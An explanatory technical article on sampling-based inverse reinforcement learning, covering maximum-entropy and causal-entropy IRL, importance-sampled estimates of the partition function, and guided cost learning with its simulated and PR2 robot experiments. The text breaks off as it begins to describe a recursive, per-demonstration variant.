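# Sampling-based inverse reinforcement learning: guided cost learning, GAIL and adversarial IRL

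## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its intractable normalising constant

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, which scores states or actions, and an algorithm finds by trial and error a way of acting that scores well. The reward is easy to write for chess (one point for a win, minus one for a loss) but not for driving, because a good driver trades speed against comfort, fuel and risk in proportions that nobody has put into a formula, although millions of people can demonstrate them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000. Economists had been working on a closely related problem, estimating preferences from sequences of choices, since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse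 Reinforcement Learning*.

Maximum-entropy IRL, introduced in 2008, is the formulation that most later work builds on. Fitting it requires a sum over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, which is intractable in large problems. Guided cost learning, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial IRL (AIRL), which appeared between 2016 and 2018, avoid this sum by running a policy in the environment and learning from the trajectories it produces.

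Such a method can be judged against three goals. *Imitation* means matching the expert's behaviour in the training environment. *Reward recovery* means learning the expert's true reward, up to changes that don't affect behaviour. *Transfer* means learning a reward that still produces the right behaviour after the environment changes. Success at imitation is evidence of success at the other two, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

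### Demonstrations, and the trouble with copying them

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent in state s takes an action a, and the *dynamics* P(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state s'. A reward r scores each step, a discount factor γ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less, and the process runs for a horizon of T steps. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* τ is a sequence of states and actions. A *rollout* is a trajectory produced by running a policy, and a *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of the expert. In IRL the learner is given demonstrations but not the reward.

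Behavioural cloning trains a policy without inferring a reward. It uses ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct label. This is simple and often good enough. But supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, while a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. A small mistake leads to a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where the next mistake is more likely.

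Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and some problems reach that order of growth. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, T²ε is 25, whereas errors that did not compound would add only about 0.5. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, adds these examples to the dataset and retrains. The excess then grows as uTε, where u bounds how much one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over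 afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small. However, DAgger needs the expert to be available throughout training.

More recent theory gives better guarantees for behaviour cloning in some settings and worse ones in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by minus the log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They showed that the shortfall from the expert's performance grows linearly with the horizon if the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert, and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon once rewards were rescaled to remove the effect of episode length. For continuous actions, though, *The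 Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the dynamics are stable. The two results are consistent because, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out, guarantees like Foster's require estimating the expert in information-theoretic distances, which is not feasible for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. Compounding error therefore remains a worst-case concern, particularly for robots, though the walker experiment suggests that the worst case is not typical.

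IRL instead infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. A reward that describes the goal of the task also scores states that the expert never visited, so a policy trained on it can learn to recover from mistakes. But the inverse problem is ill-posed because many rewards fit the same behaviour; for example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal.

### The model and its gradient

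In early IRL, researchers assumed that the reward was linear in known state features, r(s) = θ·f(s), where f(s) might list a road's speed limit and number of lanes, and θ holds the unknown weights. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng observed in 2004 that a policy whose expected feature totals equal the expert's earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever θ is. But many policies, and mixtures of policies, match the same totals.

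Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, broke the tie with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature totals, choose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond what the data require. For deterministic dynamics the solution has an exponential form. In terms of cost, c = −r, added up along the trajectory, it is

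p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) over all feasible trajectories.

Z is the *partition function*, or normalising constant, which turns scores into probabilities. Two trajectories with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. The model can therefore account for an expert who sometimes takes a poor route, because it gives poor routes a low but nonzero probability. Earlier methods that required the demonstration to beat every alternative by a margin could not handle such lapses well.

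Normalising one action at a time would take less computation, and some earlier models did this, but Ziebart and colleagues show the problem with an example. Three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that normalises at each junction splits its probability evenly between the two first moves, then splits the shared route's half again. The paths therefore get 50%, 25% and 25%, even though their rewards are equal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses a single constant Z to normalise over whole trajectories so that each path gets a third.

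To fit the model, one adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average log-probability of the demonstrations,

L(θ) = −E_expert[c(τ)] − log Z.

The first term is easy to differentiate. For the second,

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(−c(τ)) · (−∇c(τ)) = −E_p[∇c(τ)],

because exp(−c(τ))/Z is just p(τ) again. Putting the two together and writing r for −c,

∇L = E_expert[∇r(τ)] − E_p[∇r(τ)].

The gradient of L is the average reward gradient over the expert's trajectories minus the average over the model's. For a linear reward, these are averages of the features. If the expert uses motorways more than the model currently predicts, the reward for motorways goes up, and learning stops when the two averages agree. With a linear reward and deterministic dynamics, every local maximum of L is global. The formula also holds for a neural-network reward, but L may then have local maxima that are not global.

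We can compute the expert's average from the recordings alone. The model's average is taken over all possible trajectories, weighted by probabilities that depend on Z, and it changes whenever θ changes. With 4 actions and 50 steps, there are 4⁵⁰ action sequences, or about 10³⁰. A machine that scored a trillion of them per second would take about 40 billion years to compute a single gradient step.

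### Exact computation on the streets of Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues avoided the enumeration by dynamic programming. Trajectories that pass through the same state share all their possible continuations, and since total reward is a sum, its exponential is a product, so one can compute the continuations once and reuse them. Let Z(s) stand for the sum of exponentiated rewards over everything that can follow from state s. The backward pass sets Z(s) = 1 at the horizon and then works towards the start:

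Z(s,a) = exp(r(s)) · Σ P(s'|s,a) Z(s'), summed over next states s', and Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a), summed over actions.

The ratio Z(s,a)/Z(s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Starting from the initial state, a forward pass uses these probabilities and the dynamics to compute the expected number of visits to each state, one time step at a time. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the model's average in the gradient. On a grid of 10,000 squares with deterministic moves, 4 actions and 50 steps, the backward pass takes about two million small operations.

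They tested the method on taxi driving. They modelled the road network around Pittsburgh as a deterministic decision process with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections), and described each segment and turn by 22 features. GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks yielded roughly 13,000 trips. After discarding short and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403. To save time, they normalised over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of every possible path.

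On the test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.38% for a baseline that picks the fastest route and 77.74% for the best rival learned model. The lead over that rival is about one percentage point, but statistically significant. Rawat and Rust describe the result as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths, which overstates it, because the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance on only 52.98% of trips. The test measured how well the model imitated drivers. It could not check the fitted weights, because the drivers' true reward was unknown, and it used the same streets as training.

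Road networks suit the method unusually well because their states form a finite list and the map gives the dynamics. Neither is true of a robot arm. Its joint angles and velocities are continuous, and a grid with N points in each of d dimensions has N^d cells. Seven joints, each with an angle and a velocity, make 14 dimensions, so even a crude grid of ten points per dimension has 10¹⁴ states. A neural network might replace the table, but the recursion also needs P(s'|s,a), and no one has that formula for a gripper pushing a cup. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) notes that exact computation of Z is practical only in small, discrete domains and impossible where the dynamics are unknown. One can still run the robot and record what happens, so later methods estimate the model's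 average from sampled rollouts, with weights that correct for the distribution the samples came from.

### Causal entropy: a correction for random dynamics

The exponential model is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random dynamics, the 2008 paper multiplies exp(−c(τ)) by the trajectory's transition probabilities. This approximation assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, and when that assumption fails, the model is biased in a specific direction.

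*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a small example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a longer route that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. The expected reward of the shortcut is −49.5. But the backward recursion above averages *exponentiated* values, so it rates the shortcut at log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰), which is about 0.31. The −100 outcome barely affects this value because e⁻¹⁰⁰ is negligible compared with e. Without discounting, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut one time in three. If the discount factor is small enough that the longer route loses most of its value by arriving later, the shortcut becomes the more likely choice. In effect, the model treats the agent as able to guarantee the good outcome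 of a coin toss by accepting a penalty of log 2.

The cause lies in what the model maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the environment, and an agent who gets credit for the second part has a reason to seek out unpredictable places. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this the "bonus entropy". Ziebart removed it in 2010 by maximising only the *causal entropy*, the expected sum of −log π(a|s) along the trajectory (discounted like the rewards). Each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising causal entropy under the same feature-matching constraint gives the policy

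π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')].

This is *soft value iteration*, which replaces the hard maximum over actions in the usual equations for an optimal policy with a smooth one. The only change from the 2008 model that matters for the shortcut is that the expectation now averages the values V(s') instead of their exponentials. The shortcut is now correctly valued at −49.5, and the model's probability of taking it drops to practically zero.

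The gradient is still the expert's average minus the model's, and when the dynamics are deterministic the causal-entropy model coincides with the 2008 model, with Z = exp V(s₀) for the starting state s₀. Causal entropy does not ease the computational problem, because soft value iteration requires the list of states and the dynamics, as the older recursion did. The sampled methods did not fully adopt the correction either. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning rests on the 2008 model, which is well-founded only for deterministic dynamics, and that many of the key results for AIRL also require determinism.

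### The constant as the answer to a planning problem

Another way of looking at Z explains why training a policy should help compute it. In a toy problem with only four possible trajectories, of cost 0, 1, 2 and 5, the exponentials exp(−c) are 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007, so Z = 1.510 and log Z = 0.41. Dividing each exponential by Z gives trajectory probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.004.

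Suppose the demonstrations are split evenly between the trajectories of cost 0 and cost 1, and the learner can adjust each trajectory's reward separately. The gradient for each reward is then the trajectory's observed frequency minus its probability under the model. For the trajectory of cost 1, this is 0.50 − 0.24 = +0.26, so its reward rises. For the trajectory of cost 0, it is 0.50 − 0.66 = −0.16. Its reward falls even though the expert chose it half the time, because the model gave it too high a probability.

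Now let q be any distribution over the four trajectories, with entropy H(q) = −Σ q log q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when q = p, is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p) = −H(q) + E_q[c] + log Z,

where the last step substitutes log p = −c − log Z. Rearranging,

E_q[r] + H(q) = log Z − KL(q‖p).

The left side depends only on q and the costs. It never exceeds log Z and equals it exactly when q = p, so log Z is the maximum, over all q, of expected reward plus entropy. The numbers for three choices of q are as follows.

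| Distribution q | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum | Shortfall from log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the four | −2.00 | 1.39 | −0.61 | 1.03 |
| Always the cheapest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| The model's own p | −0.45 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0 |

The uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy but puts half its probability on low-reward trajectories. Always choosing the highest-reward trajectory maximises expected reward but gives zero entropy. The shortfall in each row is the KL divergence from q to p.

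Maximising expected reward plus entropy is a task that reinforcement learning algorithms can attempt by trial and error, without a formula for the dynamics. A policy trained that way has a trajectory distribution q close to p, and its rollouts can then stand in for samples from the model. (With random dynamics a policy cannot produce every q, because it does not choose the outcomes. Determinism enters here again.)

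The formula also implies that a badly trained policy can make the reward appear to explain the data better than it does. If the policy has not yet found the other good trajectories, its sum is too low, and using that sum in place of log Z overestimates the probability of the demonstrations. With the uniform q, for example, the lowest-cost trajectory would get a "probability" of exp(0.61), or 1.85.

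Substituting the maximum into the log-likelihood turns the whole fitting problem into a contest:

maximise over r, and minimise over q, the quantity E_expert[r] − E_q[r] − H(q).

Training adjusts the reward function to score the expert's behaviour above the policy's, and adjusts the policy to maximise the current reward while staying as random as possible.

### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were already a well-known contest of this kind when the sampling-based methods appeared. A GAN is a pair of models trained together to produce samples resembling a dataset, most famously images. The *generator* turns random noise into a sample x. The *discriminator* estimates D(x), the probability that x came from the data and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two.

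Let p(x) now be the density of the real data and q(x) the density of the generator's output. The discriminator minimises the classification loss

−E_p[log D(x)] − E_q[log(1 − D(x))],

and the generator tries to make that loss large. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator follows from calculus at each point x separately. Setting the derivative of −p log D − q log(1 − D) with respect to D to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and hence

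D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In the four-trajectory example, with p as the data and a uniform generator, the optimal discriminator outputs about 0.73, 0.49, 0.26 and 0.02. The generator improves by moving probability towards the first trajectory and away from the last. It cannot improve further once q = p, when D is ½ everywhere and the loss is log 4. Gleave and Toyer explain that the optimal discriminator's loss is log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree.

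That theory assumes a perfect discriminator and an unrestricted generator. In practice, Finn and colleagues note, a generator trained on the negative of the discriminator's loss gets very little signal when its samples are easy to tell from real ones, as is usual early in training. Practitioners commonly train the generator to maximise log D instead. Finn and colleagues add the two objectives, so the generator maximises log D − log(1 − D), which equals log p − log q for the optimal discriminator.

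The probability q(x) that an image generator produces a given image usually can't be computed, so the discriminator has to learn the ratio of p to q from samples alone. With a policy, the probability of each action is available as π(a|s), so the denominator of the ratio is already known.

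## Guided cost learning on a robot arm: estimating the constant from policy rollouts

Because a policy's action probabilities are available, its rollouts can be used to estimate the partition function Z. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) built an IRL algorithm on this idea and ran it on a real robot arm, with a neural network as the cost function and no formula for the dynamics. Earlier researchers had also estimated Z from samples, but they used a fixed sampling distribution, whereas guided cost learning keeps retraining the sampling policy on the current cost.

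### Importance sampling

Let q(τ) be the density of trajectories under the sampling policy. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by q(τ) gives

Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) = E_q[exp(−c(τ))/q(τ)].

Z is now an expectation under q, so one can approximate it by running the policy M times and averaging:

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ w_j, where w_j = exp(−c(τ_j))/q(τ_j).

The *importance weight* w_j corrects for having sampled from q. It is large for trajectories that q rarely produces and small for those that q produces often. (For continuous states and actions the sum over trajectories becomes an integral, and nothing else changes.) Substituting Ẑ for Z in the log-likelihood and differentiating gives

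∇L ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇r(τ_i) − Σ (w_j / Σw) ∇r(τ_j),

where the first sum runs over the N demonstrations and the second over the rollouts. This is the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL with a weighted average of rollouts in place of the average over all possible trajectories. For a neural-network reward, ordinary backpropagation computes it.

Averaged over many repetitions, Ẑ equals Z for any q that gives every trajectory some probability, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that, for the four trajectories of cost 0, 1, 2 and 5, where Z is 1.51, q gives the zero-cost trajectory probability 0.01 and the others 0.33 each. Ten rollouts miss the zero-cost trajectory with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the estimate then averages 0.52, a third of the true value. If that trajectory turns up once, its weight is 1/0.01 = 100 and the estimate jumps to about 10.5. These occasional overestimates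 offset the frequent underestimates, which keeps the average correct.

Missing a trajectory in the rollouts can also reverse the sign of the gradient. With demonstrations split evenly between the trajectories of cost 0 and cost 1, the exact gradient is −0.16 for the reward of the first and +0.26 for the reward of the second. If the ten rollouts miss the first trajectory and divide about evenly among the rest, the estimated model probabilities are 0, 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the two gradients become +0.50 and −0.22.

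The best q is the model's distribution p, which is proportional to exp(−c(τ)). Every weight then equals Z, so one rollout is enough. But p depends on the cost being learned, so no q chosen in advance can be best throughout training.

### Sampling from a fixed distribution

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used importance sampling to do without a model of the dynamics. Their method starts from a baseline policy with trajectory distribution Q. Among the distributions P whose feature totals match the expert's to within a tolerance, it looks for the one with the smallest relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) from Q. The solution is

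P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where f(τ) holds the discounted feature totals of the trajectory. The reward has to be linear in these features.

It might seem that Q(τ) can't be computed without the dynamics, since the probability of a trajectory includes the probability of every transition. Boularias and colleagues write Q(τ) = D(τ)U(τ), where D is the product of the transition probabilities and U is the product of the baseline's action probabilities. A rollout from a sampling policy π has density D(τ)π(τ), with π(τ) the product of π's action probabilities. The importance weight is therefore

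D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / (D(τ)π(τ)) = (U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ)),

and the unknown D cancels. It is enough to run the system and record what happens. The target distribution has the same form as the 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues, though, so relative entropy IRL shares that model's optimism about random outcomes.

In two of Boularias and colleagues' experiments, the sampling policy picked actions uniformly at random. One used a 50-by-50 grid on which moves failed 30% of the time. They gave each method ten demonstrations, then used the true dynamics to find the best policy for each learned reward. Relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the expert's after only ten random rollouts. Maximum-entropy IRL with a dynamics model fitted to random rollouts earned an average reward of zero, because errors in the fitted model kept the method from learning that the goal was valuable. The other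 experiment used a simulated racetrack, where cars always started from the same line and the dynamics were easier to estimate. There, the two methods did about equally well.

They also tried ball-in-a-cup, a children's game of swinging a ball on a string and catching it in a cup. From ten recorded human catches and 1,000 sampled trajectories, the method learned a reward that led to successful catches every time. Two design choices made this considerably easier. The reward was a weighted sum of 290 hand-designed features, including a group that indicated whether the ball was in the cup, and the policy search used to test the reward started from slightly perturbed human movements.

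Random actions are a poor way to sample when good trajectories are rare. An arm that picks joint torques at random will almost never put a peg in a hole, so its rollouts resemble the ten that missed the best trajectory. Path integral IRL instead samples near the demonstrations. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied it to robot grasping and to choosing among arm postures that put the hand in the same place. It assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning better than small variations on it. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson describe the procedure in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*. One generates a set of trajectories around each demonstration, treats them all as worse than the demonstration, and solves a convex problem for the feature weights. The method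 needs little computation because it doesn't require finding an optimal policy. But the samples contain no information about trajectories far from the demonstrations, so a cost function fitted to them can be low where it should be high.

One precursor did add samples as the cost changed. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, began with 50 trajectories around a single demonstration, fitted the cost, computed the best trajectory for that cost, added it to the set and repeated the process. If the fitted cost was wrongly low somewhere, the new trajectory would go there and the next fit would correct it. The method needed a known dynamics model, and they tested it only on a simulated two-dimensional point mass and called the results preliminary. They also left out the importance weights, treating the sample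 set as if it were the whole space of trajectories.

### Retraining the sampler on the current cost

Guided cost learning replaces the fixed q with a policy that it improves in every round. Earlier IRL algorithms typically solved a complete planning problem each time they adjusted the reward. Finn and colleagues instead put the cost update inside the loop of a policy search, so each round needs only one policy improvement step. The algorithm is as follows.

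1. Start with a controller q₁, either random or fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the current controller on the robot a few times (five in the simulated tasks) and record the rollouts.
3. Add them to the set of all rollouts so far.
4. Update the cost network on the demonstrations and this set, using stochastic gradient steps.
5. Improve the controller on the new cost, using only the latest rollouts, and go back to step 2.

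Guided cost learning returns both the cost function and the final controller. It uses the same rollouts to improve the controller and to estimate the normalizing constant Z, so learning the cost function needs no extra time on the robot.

The controller is *linear-Gaussian*, meaning that the action at each time step is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, with separate coefficients for each step. To improve it, Finn and colleagues use a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. They fit a linear model of the dynamics at each time step by regressing the next state on the current state and action. They then apply the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard backward recursion that finds the best controller for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Five rollouts alone are far too few for this regression. The simulated arm in the peg task has 26 state dimensions and 7 joints,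 so each predicted quantity depends on 33 inputs. But the dynamics are similar at neighbouring time steps, so the algorithm fits a rough model to all the data and uses it as a prior for each regression.

The fitted dynamics are accurate only near the rollouts used to fit them, so an unconstrained update could choose a controller that performs well under the linear model but behaves quite differently on the robot. Each update must therefore keep the KL divergence between the new and old trajectory distributions below a limit ε. The algorithm adjusts ε by comparing the predicted and actual improvement in cost, measuring both with the cost function that produced the update. The limit also keeps the algorithm from optimizing the controller too far for an early cost estimate that may be wrong.

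If the controller only minimised expected cost, it would lose its randomness and stop producing the varied samples needed to estimate Z. Finn and colleagues instead have it minimise expected cost minus entropy, E_q[c] − H(q). The minimum over q is −log Z, reached when q equals p, the ideal sampling distribution.

### Old rollouts and added demonstrations

The pooled rollouts come from many controllers, so no single q gives the right weights. The algorithm treats them as samples from the average of the controllers' densities, (q₁ + … + q_k)/k, and divides by that average. A trajectory that the current controller rarely produces then gets a moderate weight if an earlier controller produced it often.

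The stochastic gradient steps caused a further difficulty. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch of rollouts. In terms of cost, it minimises

(average cost of the demonstrations) + log (average weight of the rollouts).

If no trajectory in the rollout batch resembles a demonstration, a flexible network can lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit and without affecting the second term, so the objective falls towards minus infinity. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently, and they fixed it by adding the demonstration batch to the rollout batch. The second term then includes exp(−c) for the demonstrations and rises at least as fast as their average cost falls, so the objective is bounded below.

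Adding demonstrations also makes the estimate of Z much less erratic. Mix the bad q of the four-trajectory example half and half with demonstrations that are split evenly between the two cheapest trajectories. The cheapest one now has probability (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. Ten samples miss it about 5% of the time instead of 90%, and its weight falls from 100 to about 4. (In a paper later the same year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed that with this kind of mixture the cost update matches that of a GAN discriminator with the policy's density built in.)

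Computing these weights requires the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown when a human provides them. Finn and colleagues estimated it by fitting a single Gaussian to the demonstrated trajectories. This is crude, because if a person sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the trajectories don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Regularising a flexible cost

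The cost network turns the state x into a vector of learned features y(x) and computes

c(x,u) = ‖A y(x) + b‖² + w‖u‖²,

where u is the vector of motor torques and w is a fixed weight. In simulation these networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, to be fitted from a few dozen demonstrations at most. So flexible a cost makes the ambiguity of IRL worse. Finn and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the objective.

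The *local constant rate* penalty applies to demonstrations and rollouts alike. It sums the squared change in slope of the cost along a trajectory:

Σ [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]².

A cost that runs 10, 8, 6, 4 incurs no penalty, while one that runs 10, 9, 5, 4 incurs a penalty of 18, even though both fall by the same total. This term favours costs that are easy to optimise, because a cost with sudden cliffs and plateaus may rank trajectories correctly but gives a policy search little guidance.

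The *monotonic* penalty applies to demonstrations only and encourages their cost to fall over time:

Σ [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]².

Finn and colleagues say this regularizer encourages the cost to decrease strictly over a demonstration, although the printed formula does not penalize rises of up to 1 per step. The idea is that someone placing a plate or inserting a peg gets steadily closer to finishing.

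In ablations on the simulated reaching and peg tasks, the constant-rate penalty improved performance in all four settings, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The monotonic penalty helped in three of the four. Both penalties add assumptions that suit a movement with a clear end point, but the monotonic assumption would be wrong for walking, where a good stride brings the walker no closer to a final posture. A cost that satisfies these assumptions is easier to optimise, but not necessarily closer to what the demonstrator wanted.

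### Tests in simulation

To test the estimator against a known answer, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations from four Gaussian trajectory distributions. In each, a point mass travels to the origin from a different starting position. With importance weights based on the true density of the demonstrations, the KL divergence between the learned and true trajectory distributions was 230.66 summed over 100 time steps, or about 2.3 per step. With a fitted Gaussian density, which is all that would be available in practice, it was 272.71. The learned distribution had about the right mean trajectory but much too large a variance when they left out the importance weights, and zero variance when they left out the entropy term.

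The four-trajectory example shows why dropping the weights has this effect. Suppose the policy already samples from p. The correct weighted average then gives the lowest-cost trajectory probability 0.66. Leaving out the division by q but keeping the factor exp(−c) counts the preference for low-cost trajectories twice, once in how often they appear and once in the factor, and raises the estimate to 0.87. The learner compensates by making the cost roughly half as steep as it should be in this idealised case, and a policy trained on a flatter cost spreads out more. Kalakrishnan and colleagues had suggested dropping the weights, so the check addresses a real disagreement. But it compares trajectories, not cost functions, so it is direct evidence only that the method imitates.

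The main simulated comparison used three tasks of increasing difficulty: steering a point around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. A policy trained on a known cost provided the demonstrations. The baselines were relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, which Finn and colleagues extended to use the same kind of neural-network cost. They drew the baselines' background samples from either a random controller or a controller fitted to the demonstrations.

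Guided cost learning generally performed better than the competing methods on the harder tasks. Giving those methods more samples generally did not improve their results, because the new samples came from the same distribution as the old ones. This supports the view that where the samples come from matters more than how many there are. The comparison is also a fairly clean test of adaptive sampling, since the competing methods used the same class of cost functions.

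### Plates and almonds

The real-world experiments used one arm of a PR2, a research robot. The learned controller set the torques at the arm's seven joints. People provided 25 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the arm by hand, though the appendix gives 20 for the dish task. Each rollout lasted five seconds. The experiments compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, the better of the two alternatives in simulation.

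In the dish task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a rack. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. Before trying IRL, Finn and colleagues had written a cost function by hand, but it produced fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate. The demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the algorithm then learned on a tenth position among them.

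In the pouring task, the robot carried a cup of 15 almonds to a second cup and tipped them in. The score was the percentage of almonds that landed in the target cup. The robot had no direct measurement of the target cup's position, so both it and the cost function had to rely on visual features that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, had extracted from 3,000 camera frames.

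| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained alongside the cost | New policy trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Guided cost learning needed only 90 rollouts in the dish task, or seven and a half minutes of motion, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions in the pouring task. Relative entropy IRL had 100 for the dish task and 150 for pouring. The affine cost has the same form as the network's but uses the raw state instead of learned features. Its complete failure at pouring suggests that the task needs a more flexible cost. But flexibility had limits, since an attempt to learn a cost directly from image pixels failed.

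In the pouring task, the policy that guided cost learning trained while the cost was still changing scored 84.7%, or between 12 and 13 almonds out of 15. When Finn and colleagues optimised a new policy from scratch on the finished cost, it scored 34%, or about 5 almonds. Relative entropy IRL returns only a cost, on which one then has to train a policy, so its 10% should be compared with the 34% when judging the learned costs. Guided cost learning still does better in that comparison, but by a much smaller margin.

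Finn and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the learned cost is only locally valid. The gradient adjusts the cost on demonstrations and sampled rollouts. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and no term in the objective corrects its output. This does little harm during training, because when the policy reaches states where the cost is wrongly low, its rollouts enter the sample set and the next update raises the cost there. A new policy trained on the frozen cost can reach similar states, but the cost is no longer updated. Finn and colleagues also suggest that running cost learning on a new cup position provides information about task variation that the demonstrations cover only thinly.

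This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The policy search is a local method, so it could fail even with a good cost if it started in the wrong place. To tell which happened, one would have to check whether the failed pours had a low learned cost, which would mean the cost is wrong, or a high one, which would mean the search got stuck. The size of the drop is also uncertain because there were only two cup positions.

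In the dish task, a policy trained on the finished cost succeeded every time, including for other target positions. Much of this generalisation was built into the input, because the cost function received the gripper's position *relative to the target*. The same motion relative to the target slot therefore gets the same cost wherever the slot is. In the pouring task, the network had to learn the relation between the gripper and the cup from camera features, and it generalised poorly.

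Finn and colleagues advise keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That is reasonable for someone who wants a robot that pours almonds, but it gives up the main advantage IRL was supposed to have over copying, which is a reward that can be reused when conditions change. Later researchers turned the comparison in the last two columns into a routine test, in which they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it.

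### Updating the cost after every demonstration

Guided cost learning works in batches and keeps all its old rollouts, which is inconvenient when demonstrations arrive one at a time and the learner must respond immediately. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to that setting. The motivating case is an aircraft or other target that must infer a pursuing radar's objective during the pursuit.

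The obstacle is the logarithm of an average in the objective, which doesn't split into one term per trajectory. If the cost and the sampling density are bounded, then

log (average of w_j) ≤ (average of log w_j) + constant,

and the constant doesn't depend on the cost parameters θ. Since log w_j = −c(τ_j) − log q(τ_j), and q stays fixed during a cost update, minimising the upper bound amounts to minimising

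(average cost of the demonstrations) − (average cost of the rollouts).

The importance weights have disappeared. Both the density and the factor exp(−c) are gone, whereas the point-mass check dropped only the density. A plain average over the policy's rollouts is the right estimate for the maximum-entropy gradient if the policy matches the model's distribution p, but nothing corrects the error if the policy lags behind the cost. The bound offers little protection, because its constant can be large. For the four trajectories with a uniform q, the constant is about 3.6, while the gap between the two sides without it is 1.03. The method therefore depends more heavily than guided cost learning on having a good policy at every step.

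The new objective pairs each demonstration with one rollout, and the algorithm updates θ after every pair:

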